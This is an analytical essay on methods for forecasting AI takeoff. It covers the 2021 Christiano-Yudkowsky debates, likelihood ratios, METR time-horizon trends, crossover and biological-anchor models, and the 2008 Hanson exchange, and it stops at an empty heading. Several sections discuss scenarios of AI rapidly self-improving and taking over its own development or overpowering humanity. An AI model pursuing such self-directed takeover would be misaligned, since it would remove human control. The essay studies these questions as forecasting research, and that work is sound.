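# Trend extrapolation and mechanism models as ways of forecasting AI takeoff

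## The 2021 conversations and what the two sides expected

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers who expect such a period disagree about how long it will last and what people will notice while it is under way. In the autumn of 2021, two of them, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated these questions in writing over several weeks without settling them. They also found that they disagreed about how to forecast takeoff and when a forecaster can claim that events have proved a forecast right.

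Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger from machines much more intelligent than people. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and in 2021 founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra, who joined for the second round, forecast AI progress at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She acted as a go-between but was not quite neutral, since she and Christiano are married.

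Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff speed in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, much as the Industrial Revolution had. Yudkowsky thought the decisive part might take anything from a few hours to a few years. Christiano later became the best-known defender of the gradual view, although he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's April 2022 summary in Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

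The 2021 exchange grew out of a debate about the difficulty of alignment between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo, on the chat service Discord. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to an essay by Christiano, and on 14 September Yudkowsky went through it section by section, typing objections as he read. Christiano joined late that evening, and the two continued past midnight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed on 20 and 21 September, and Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 3 and 4 November. MIRI (2021) published the first of these logs on its blog on 22 November, and more followed until February 2022. Rob Bensinger edited the series and posted it as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, deliberately leaving the text rough. Most of the figures in it are guesses made during live debate.

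### Christiano: years of upheaval first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) started the debate. It tried to replace the vague words "slow" and "fast" with something measurable. It defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, AI passes abruptly from limited effect to decisive power, without years of economic upheaval first.

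Even the slow version would require the world economy to grow faster than it ever has. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Christiano also expected the earlier steps to come in order, with an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) before a two-year doubling (about 41%).

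"Slow" here means that AI has enormous effects before anyone builds a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability in nearly everything. Christiano liked to say that a slower takeoff means a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was disingenuous. He said that people who believed in slow takeoff usually expected the big effects to come later than he did. Each man was right relative to his own starting point, because Christiano counted back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counted forward from 2021.

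The participants in the 2021 conversations repeatedly used world output to measure takeoff. A later report from Open Philanthropy instead defined takeoff time as the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will have a slightly less capable AI before anyone has an extremely capable one. He thought the earlier AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the later one would bring. If a company could raise some sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, he argued, then six months earlier someone would have had an incentive to raise half as much for a system that could merely transform the world, and to collect enormous profits for half a year.

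In the chats he predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually from a poor start and speed up programming a great deal before the end. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and on hardware research at around $100 billion, and expected the total to reach something like trillions. He thought AI's output might double every year for a while. Once AI contributed more than people did to improving AI, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. According to MIRI's index to the conversations, he thought systems like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, were already essentially the right technology, and developers mainly had to keep scaling them up.

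### Yudkowsky: ordinary growth, then an abrupt end

Yudkowsky said that the essay's account of fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year, did not describe his view. His mainline expectation, he wrote, was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no period of very rapid economic growth first. (Christiano looked up the growth rate and found it was nearer 3 or 4%, which does not affect the argument.) Yudkowsky was also willing to argue using Christiano's definition. If a superintelligence consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he expected no four-year doubling before it.

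Yudkowsky had an economic reason for expecting the quiet. He argued that regulation and slow adoption limit output far more than a shortage of cleverness does. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. An AI able to build houses would face the same laws that stop people from building them. World output is also the sum of many things, with bottlenecks at every stage of production, so a leap at one stage barely raises the total. He therefore expected output to stay on trend until some AI could bypass the human economy.

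Christiano and Cotra answered that Yudkowsky had picked the wrong industries. Housing and medicine are heavily regulated, but chip design, factories, logistics and software mostly are not, and Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to manage the load on its own AI chips. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that if AI became deeply involved in the whole cycle of chip manufacture, that would be a more material part of an AI's rise to power than he usually pictured.

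Yudkowsky accepted the first step of the two-step argument, with qualifications. He agreed that an hour before the first nuclear pile at the University of Chicago went critical, there was an almost-critical pile, but he did not accept that the almost-critical version must matter. He said a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect, and asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. Much of his confidence came from the fact that humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains but very different effects on the planet.

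Cotra then wondered how much the two disagreed about the technology itself. Yudkowsky had previously said that going from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours or a couple of years, and Christiano believed it would take about the latter. She thought they might differ mainly over how the earlier systems would affect the world.

To "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself, unaided, to vastly superhuman ability. Christiano expected the time an AI would need to do this to fall along a smooth curve, perhaps halving every year. An AI that needed two years would then exist long before one that needed two hours. Halving every year would put about thirteen years between them, though Christiano claimed only that the gap would be "years". In Cotra's restatement, the time was infinite for the systems of the day, because they would never foom. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity straight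 to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and shrink from there. Christiano said that was probably the main disagreement.

Much practical planning depends on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten explains, everyone can see that something huge is happening before the situation becomes desperate, and researchers can test AIs a little below human level to see how they behave. In a fast takeoff, researchers don't get that chance, so their safety methods have to work the first time.

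### The argument about who had been surprised

Near the end of his commentary on 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who finds the essay persuasive "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 was the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought people who relied on smooth graphs kept failing to foresee jumps.

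Christiano opened the live debate by disputing this. He said that, to the extent Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they looked much more wrong than right, and he offered bets about 2025. Yudkowsky replied that those years had gone further in his direction than even he had expected, and conceded that this was a way of being wrong. But when Christiano pressed him for predictions, he said that his more confident statements were about a late stage, after AI had risen out of what he called the turbulence of the atmosphere. Christiano found this unacceptable because Yudkowsky was also claiming that events had proved him right, which Christiano said required stating some expectation beforehand.

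That demand relies on three simple tools. A probability forecast attaches a number to a possible event, such as an 80% chance that a product's revenue will double next year. A single outcome can't prove that number right or wrong unless it was 0% or 100%, but it can support one forecast over another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so, and is the probability one forecast gave to the event that happened divided by the probability the other gave to it.

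Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, are considering next year's revenue from an AI coding assistant. Ann expects steady growth, while Ben thinks almost anything could happen.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue roughly doubles | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for Ann |
| Revenue jumps more than fivefold | 5% | 30% | 6 to 1 for Ben |
| Revenue stalls | 15% | 30% | 2 to 1 for Ben |

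An onlooker who initially trusts them equally and then sees revenue double should favour Ann by 2 to 1. If they give the same figures every year and revenue doubles three years running, the ratios multiply and the odds reach 8 to 1. A fivefold jump in the fourth year lowers the odds to 8 to 6. Each uneventful year is therefore weak evidence for Ann, and one surprise can cancel the evidence from several such years.

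The same difference makes a bet possible. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if revenue doubles. Ann thinks it is worth $80 and Ben thinks it is worth $40, so if Ben sells it to her for $60, each expects to gain $20. If both had put the chance of doubling at 80%, they could not have found a price at which both expected to gain, and the onlooker could not have used the outcome to judge which of them to trust.

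Christiano complained that Yudkowsky wanted credit when surprising things happened without losing any when they didn't. They had discussed OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant then only a few weeks old. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to some starting point under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano took this to mean "who knows, could be anything", and thought that a person who believes that should lose a little credit each time the boring thing happens. He made the point more exactly on 4 November, when he said that Yudkowsky could not gain much credit by citing isolated events to which Christiano would have given a 10% chance, unless Yudkowsky had given them more than 10%. Since probabilities add up to one, Yudkowsky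 would then have had to give boring outcomes less than the 90% that Christiano gave them.

Christiano was plainly right about the logic. An event that surprises one forecaster is only weak evidence for a rival who never gave a numerical forecast of it. This does not show that Yudkowsky was wrong about takeoff, because the two may have had no numerical forecasts to disagree about.

Yudkowsky gave roughly that answer in the comments when the log came out. He summed up his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", whereas Christiano's was smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both men knew the research on good forecasting, and both would predict the next few years by extending whatever straight lines were available. If so, the ratio for those years is close to one whatever happens. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down his view of the next five years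 and take the credit if it came true, whether or not anyone had bet against him.

Christiano doubted that he and Yudkowsky agreed about the near future, but said that if they did, Yudkowsky should not claim in five years that the world looked much as he had predicted. He repeated his offer to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. About three months after the September debate, they found one question on which their probabilities differed, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano thought there should have been many. He said his beliefs about takeoff came from the same models he used for near-term questions, and he expected those models to outperform Yudkowsky's on such questions. He thought it would be an important asymmetry between them if Yudkowsky's view of advanced AI had no bearing on any near-term question where they disagreed.

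## How to forecast by extending a trend

When measurements of a quantity taken over years lie close to a line, a forecaster can extend the line to predict later values. Most of Christiano's forecasts began this way, and Yudkowsky did much the same when forecasting the next year or two. They disagreed about how far ahead anyone can trust such a line, and about which lines are relevant to takeoff at all.

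The forecaster starts with a quantity that companies pay many people to improve, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys. Such quantities often grow by a steady percentage, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where this growth makes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A quantity that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months.

Forecasters can plot a trend against time or against effort, measured in money, researchers or computing power. Extending a trend over time assumes that effort will keep growing as it has. Plotting against effort requires a separate forecast of effort, which is more work but exposes absurd assumptions, such as a project that would cost more than the world economy produces.

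A forecaster usually gets a date by finding where two curves cross. Christiano pointed out that most new technologies, such as solar power, digital computers and early cars, start out worse than what they replace and take years of work to catch up. In a large field, investors notice the new technology well before it overtakes the old one, so there is usually plenty of data from before the crossing. The forecaster should then state the margin of error, because small differences in slope compound. After 20 months, a quantity that doubles every five months is more than twice as large as one that doubles every seven.

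Trend forecasters accept that some trends break. In the comments under the log of the September debate, a defender of the gradual view argued that a trend is more reliable the more effort people put into improving the measure, provided the effort also stays on trend. Another commenter looked for exceptions, citing the Phillips curve, an economic relationship that broke down in the 1970s, and offering to bet on a sudden jump in the lifespan of laboratory mice. The defender replied that such a jump would not be very surprising, because hardly anyone seemed to be working on mouse ageing.

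Spaceflight was a better counterexample, because a rocket either reaches orbit or falls back. The defender agreed that anyone who knows of such a threshold should predict a jump there, but thought that such thresholds were rare and that AI had none. It seemed to the defender that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether AI has one.

### A current example: task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the curves that AI forecasters extend most often. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

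METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. Models succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

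In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR put the doubling time at seven months. The table compares that trend with later measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The last figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

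| Date | Measured horizon | Seven-month line |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour | 1 hour |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 38 min |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 h 50 min | 2 h 12 min |
| November 2026 (best public models) | up to 27 hours | 7 h 15 min |

Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

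So growth stayed roughly exponential, but it was faster than the trend METR had fitted to earlier years. There was some warning of this in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that the year had brought no very large jumps. Extending the line from GPT-5 at 135 days per doubling would have given a time horizon of about 24 hours by November 2026, close to what METR found.

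The next change of slope was harder to predict. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing. It was sensible to project the effort as well as the result, but the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. The pace was still a doubling every 3.6 months, or ten times a year.

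In the 2021 comments, one sceptic of smooth progress had described this kind of break. The sceptic argued that new ideas seldom make a curve jump, because their first versions are poor, but that they can change its slope. When that happens, a line fitted to the earlier data gives wrong forecasts.

METR changed its tasks along the way, which weakens the comparison. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, too short to measure models that were improving so quickly. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

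The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the 27-hour horizon is too high by that factor, the corrected figure is nearly 12 hours, well above the 7 hours that the old trend line predicted.

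Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's curve less impressive than it looks, but it can't explain the later speed-up, which happened on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

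The speed-up may also be limited to some capabilities. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is much easier to apply in those subjects because computers can check answers automatically.

### The crossover argument

Christiano also used two curves to reason about a stage with no data. One curve is how fast people improve AI. The other is how fast AI would improve itself without human help, which starts far lower and rises as the systems get better. AI takes over its own development when the second curve passes the first.

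At the crossing the two speeds are equal, so self-improvement starts at roughly the pace that people had already reached. If AI had been much faster than people at this work, Christiano argued, it would have taken over earlier. Suppose AI's output had been doubling every year. If the human and machine efforts simply add together, progress at the crossover is twice as fast, and the next doubling takes six months. The improved AI then does the following one in three months, and so on:

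6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Five of these doublings take 11.6 months and raise output 32-fold. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but most of the visible change would come near the end of the year.

The 12-month figure depends on each doubling taking half as long as the last. If each took 90% as long, the doublings would take five years in total, and if they didn't shorten at all, growth would continue at its new pace indefinitely. The argument about the starting speed doesn't show which of these is right.

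Christiano thought that people and AI working together would probably outpace AI alone. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was a handover to AI with no earlier economic impact, and he thought that was unlikely. He also applied the argument to human evolution. People took perhaps a few hundred thousand years to develop civilisation, which is roughly how long evolution needed to improve their brains much. If they had been slower, he suggested, a cleverer successor species would have developed it first.

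The argument assumes that the second curve, the speed of AI self-improvement, rises continuously. Christiano extended it all the way down to GPT-3. He guessed that after a few years of engineering, and on hardware that never failed, a billion copies of GPT-3 might take billions of years to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would get there even with a billion times as long to think. If self-improvement stays at zero until some missing piece arrives and then starts far above the human pace, the two speeds are never equal and the argument gives no starting speed.

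There is now some evidence about the approach to the crossover. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Christiano's sketch also has a doubling at the handover. But people still supervise the research at Anthropic, so the estimate describes people and AI working together and doesn't show how fast AI would go alone.

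### How often trends break

Forecasters who extend trends need some idea of how often trends break. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such breaks, which are departures from a previously steady curve. They measured the size of each break by how many years the old trend would have taken to produce the same advance. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that caused large and robust breaks.

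Those figures can't be used directly as a base rate, because the team deliberately looked for trends that might contain breaks. Many of the breaks were also in features that are only part of what people want from a technology. For example, the Paris Gun, a German siege weapon of the First World War, fired shells 40 kilometres high, six times the previous record, but was a poor weapon. Other breaks happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships but had lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so the first non-stop flight, in 1919, abruptly cut the crossing time.

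The forecaster Nuño Sempere used a sample closer to random, reviewing the histories of 50 technologies. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, plausibly contained a big break in the trend. These were quick judgements, and some depend on the choice of measure. For example, Sempere listed the transistor because of a new type invented in 1959, but the alignment researcher Rohin Shah answered that the new type was at first slower and less reliable than the old one. Another commenter added that computations per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate that year.

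Shah had used a rate of about 5% in a conversation on gradualism that MIRI published in December 2021. If one technology in 20 had caused a sudden upheaval, he would start by giving the next one a 5% chance and then adjust for whatever he learned about it. He accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field has a big break at some point in its history, but the question about AI was narrower. It concerned a break around human level, in a field that people had already worked on for 60 years. Because of this, and because he saw no specific reason to expect a break, he put the chance well below 5% before allowing for the possibility that his reasoning was wrong.

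Bensinger objected to starting from the base rate. He imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day let them build a bomb able to destroy a city. They would have learned almost nothing about the bomb's power from the history of boats and buildings, and more from even rough physics. Shah replied that "new physics" is the sort of detail that should move a forecaster off the base rate. He saw no equivalent in AI, since the human brain did not seem to him a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

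Richard Ngo thought history could help even if the technologies had little in common, because it also contains evidence about how often people make great leaps of insight and whether they tend to exaggerate how much a new technology differs from an old one.

The two camps put advanced AI in different reference classes, the sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Christiano grouped it with computers, cars and solar panels, while Yudkowsky grouped it with natural selection and the human species and admitted that this gave too few cases for statistics. The choice of reference class matters more than whether the rate for technologies is 5% or 24%. Christiano's own estimate for a fast takeoff, about one in three, was above both figures, so he evidently did not take it directly from the history of technology.

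### When the curve is right and the event doesn't happen

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and extended the growth of computing power to estimate when computers would match it. His projection of computing power was accurate, and computers reached the projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, also reasoned from the growth of computing and in 2001 gave a date of 2023. Both men were forecasting 22 years ahead.

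Moravec's forecast joined a curve to a claim that enough computing power would produce the event. Only the curve had data behind it.

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, was a much more careful attempt of the same kind. It asked when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system, which Moravec had left out. Cotra estimated the amount in six ways, each anchored to a fact about biology. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the figures:

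| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network that learns from tasks of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| The same, from tasks of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| The same, from tasks of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Computing done by one brain during childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Computing done by all animals during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome | 10^33 | 10% |

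In a rough version of the calculation, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so 10^33 would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. Together, these two trends halve the cost about every 15 months. Cotra also expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that. With these round numbers, the falling cost meets the rising budget around 2040, at about $170 billion. The full model, which combines all six estimates with wide margins of error, gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

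Yudkowsky criticized the report in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know that brains and chips use energy differently. They know much less about how each uses computation, and he thought comparing them by computation seemed reasonable only because of that ignorance.

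Yudkowsky's other main objection was that Cotra's model treats progress in algorithms as a steady reduction in the computing a known method needs, whereas he expected the builders of advanced AI to use a method that nobody yet knew. He argued that if better algorithms halve the computing needed every few years, programmers limited to the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power. He thought this was plainly false.

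Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to Open Philanthropy and MIRI, defended the emphasis on computing power. He argued that it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that researchers often find new methods once they have the machines to try them on. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more computing power helps. On this view, new algorithms matter mainly because they extend that range, which lets performance continue along the old curve.

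Christiano used data from chess to compare progress in hardware and algorithms. Modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by well over 1,000 times, so hardware had mattered more by that measure. But he added that algorithms matter more if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms can't reach it at any practical scale. He thereby conceded a good part of Yudkowsky's point, since a discount rate for algorithms works for modest extrapolations and Cotra was projecting across decades.

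Yudkowsky also expected the report's date to be too late, which was harder to defend. His imagined opponent in the essay objects that an unknown method might need more computing than the known one, and that Moravec's forecast had been too early. Yudkowsky answered that future methods would probably need less computing because they would learn more as a child does and less as evolution does. This answer is itself a loose biological comparison, which he made with some embarrassment.

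He also quoted "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put powerful AI 30 years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in Cotra's defense that the pattern looks convincing only if one ignores the outliers. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to AI Impacts' collection of past forecasts and agreed that the data didn't match the law well. Removing every forecast later than 2100 improved the fit and left a median forecast of 25 years away.

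Cotra anticipated some of these problems. The report treated a single enormous training run as useful partly because it gives an upper bound, an amount of computing that should be enough even if nobody finds a better method. Using the curves to estimate this bound is easier to defend than using them to get the median of 2052, because it doesn't require knowing how AI will arrive.

METR's curve can be misread in the same way as Moravec's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own research. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but this error is unlikely to account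 for a factor of 30. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also reports a gap in METR's newer tests, where staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. A 27-hour horizon measures performance on checkable tasks, so using it to forecast a date for automated research requires a further claim about how those tasks relate to the rest of the job.

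### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky suspected more generally that people who like smooth curves can search until they find an industry and a measure that produce one. When Christiano described progress in computer Go in units based on handicap stones, Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked the unit in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. He suggested that someone could make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending.

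Christiano answered that the Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He also said that he and others had looked at every historical example they could find, and that nobody had offered an example of a technology that behaved as Yudkowsky expected AI to. The first answer is stronger, because a measure published before an event can't have been chosen to fit it. METR published its time horizon measure in March 2025, so the measure can't have been chosen to fit anything later. Later results could therefore contradict its seven-month doubling trend, and they did.

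Fixing the measure in advance doesn't make its units meaningful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no good measure to plot on the vertical axis. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark might reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so they can't settle whether progress is speeding up.

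The shape of a trend can depend on what is measured, as chess ratings show. On the standard scale, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves steadily if one plots its rating, and exponentially if one plots its odds against a fixed opponent. Both graphs are correct, so someone arguing about takeoff could choose either.

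World output avoids most of this. It has an established unit, and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had hand-picked it for smoothness. But if Yudkowsky was right about bottlenecks, it would show AI's effects only very late.

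## How to forecast from a model of the mechanism

A forecaster can predict what will happen to an ice cube in a cup of hot water without data on past ice cubes. If someone drops 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C, heat will flow into the ice until all of it has melted and the whole cup is at about 65°C, ignoring what the cup and the air absorb. This forecast comes from a mechanism model, a causal account of how something works that the forecaster can use to work out what must happen and what can't.

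The forecaster starts by stating the causal structure. For an ice cube in hot water, heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and melting a gram of ice takes a fixed amount of heat. The next step is to work out what this structure requires and what it rules out. The ice must melt, and the water can't end up hotter than it began. The last step is to list what the model leaves open, such as which corner of the cube melts first. Forecasters are tempted to skip this step, but without it they may credit the model with predicting an event when it allowed the opposite equally.

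A club player will lose to a leading chess program. A spectator can be sure of this without being able to predict the program's moves, and a spectator who could predict them all would play as well as the program. In both the ice and chess examples, the endpoint (the final state being forecast) is easier to predict than the path (the sequence of observable events leading to it). Yudkowsky thinks this is also true of advanced AI.

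Even in these examples, a forecaster can predict something about the path as well as the endpoint. If someone keeps the cup well stirred, the water will be at about 72°C when half the ice has melted, whatever the shape of the cube. A second chess program that scored the position after every move would usually show the stronger side's advantage growing long before checkmate. Both forecasts rest on long experience of heat and of chess programs. For a machine that nobody has built, the forecaster has to trust the model itself. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued in 2008 about when that is reasonable.

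### Surface and depth: the 2008 exchange

Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) argues against reasoning from resemblance, on the grounds that no law of nature makes two things that share one property share another. His example is an AI researcher who builds a neural network and expects it to become intelligent because the brain is also a network. A researcher who doesn't know how brains produce intelligence can't tell which features to copy, and so imitates only the brain's shape.

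Hanson replied in the comments that what looks like a surface similarity to one person can be causal structure to another who understands abstractions the first does not. He had found a pattern in the history of economic growth and then tried to explain it by deeper causes, yet Yudkowsky kept calling it superficial. Another commenter worried about people imitating Yudkowsky, because reasoning from the inner workings of a case invites bias and so usually produces worse forecasts than looking up how similar cases turned out. The commenter thought Yudkowsky might be able to overcome this bias but his readers might not.

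A commenter noted much later that the passage on neural networks "aged poorly". Today's language models are neural networks that resemble brains only loosely, and they can converse and write software. Yudkowsky's general rule is still correct, since resemblance alone proves nothing, but he used it to dismiss the approach that worked.

Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view. Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* is about how widely such a record applies. Someone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours. The inference is weaker for a cat, and far weaker as a guide to death. One character objects that every software manager will now claim that his project differs from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human. The other answers that such managers are fools. Even if they are,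 this answer gives an onlooker no way to tell a foolish claim to be a special case from a correct one.

Yudkowsky's most careful statement of the method came that November, in an essay called "The Weak Inside View". Hanson and Yudkowsky had met in Oxford, and Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the growth rates of past eras. This surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers. He went on to match methods to problems:

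| Kind of problem | Method | What it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Every part behaves predictably, as in a moon rocket | Calculate from the parts | An exact result, even for something new |
| Many causally similar cases exist, as with software projects | Use the record of those cases | A range of likely outcomes |
| The underlying causes themselves are changing | Reason about the causes (the "weak inside view") | Loose conclusions, where the support is lopsided |

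He put advanced AI in the last row, where he thought a forecaster could say that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. He would not bet against someone who in 2008 extended it to 2015. But human engineers produce the trend, and all the data come from a period when their brains ran at the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, the old trend would no longer apply. Yudkowsky did not know what would replace it, and thought computing power might even rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop there. He was sure only that progress would be faster, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if it turned out slower. By his definition, a forecast is superficial when it extends a pattern past a change in what produces it.

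Hanson was doing something like this on a larger scale. He counted about four times that growth had jumped to a faster rate, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He judged from their spacing that another jump was perhaps due, after which the economy would double every week to every month. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series just stopped, Hanson said he would not be very surprised, and put the chance of the series stopping at between a quarter and a half.

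They disagreed much more about whether a single hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He thought they differed because he relied on ideas from the economics of growth, which many people had applied to many events, while Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that he had worked out himself and that no wider community had tried. Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that those abstractions worked.

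Hanson also gave an example of the kind of test he wanted. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a small team that built tools to make people more productive, then used those tools to build better ones. If self-improvement lets a small group pull far ahead, this team should have done so. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. But he already knew both outcomes when he chose that explanation, so they were only a weak test of it.

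At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky wondered how past disputes had turned out when one side extended a pattern through a change in its causes and the other reasoned about the causes. He couldn't think of an example, and supposed he might not know enough history.

### What evolution is supposed to show

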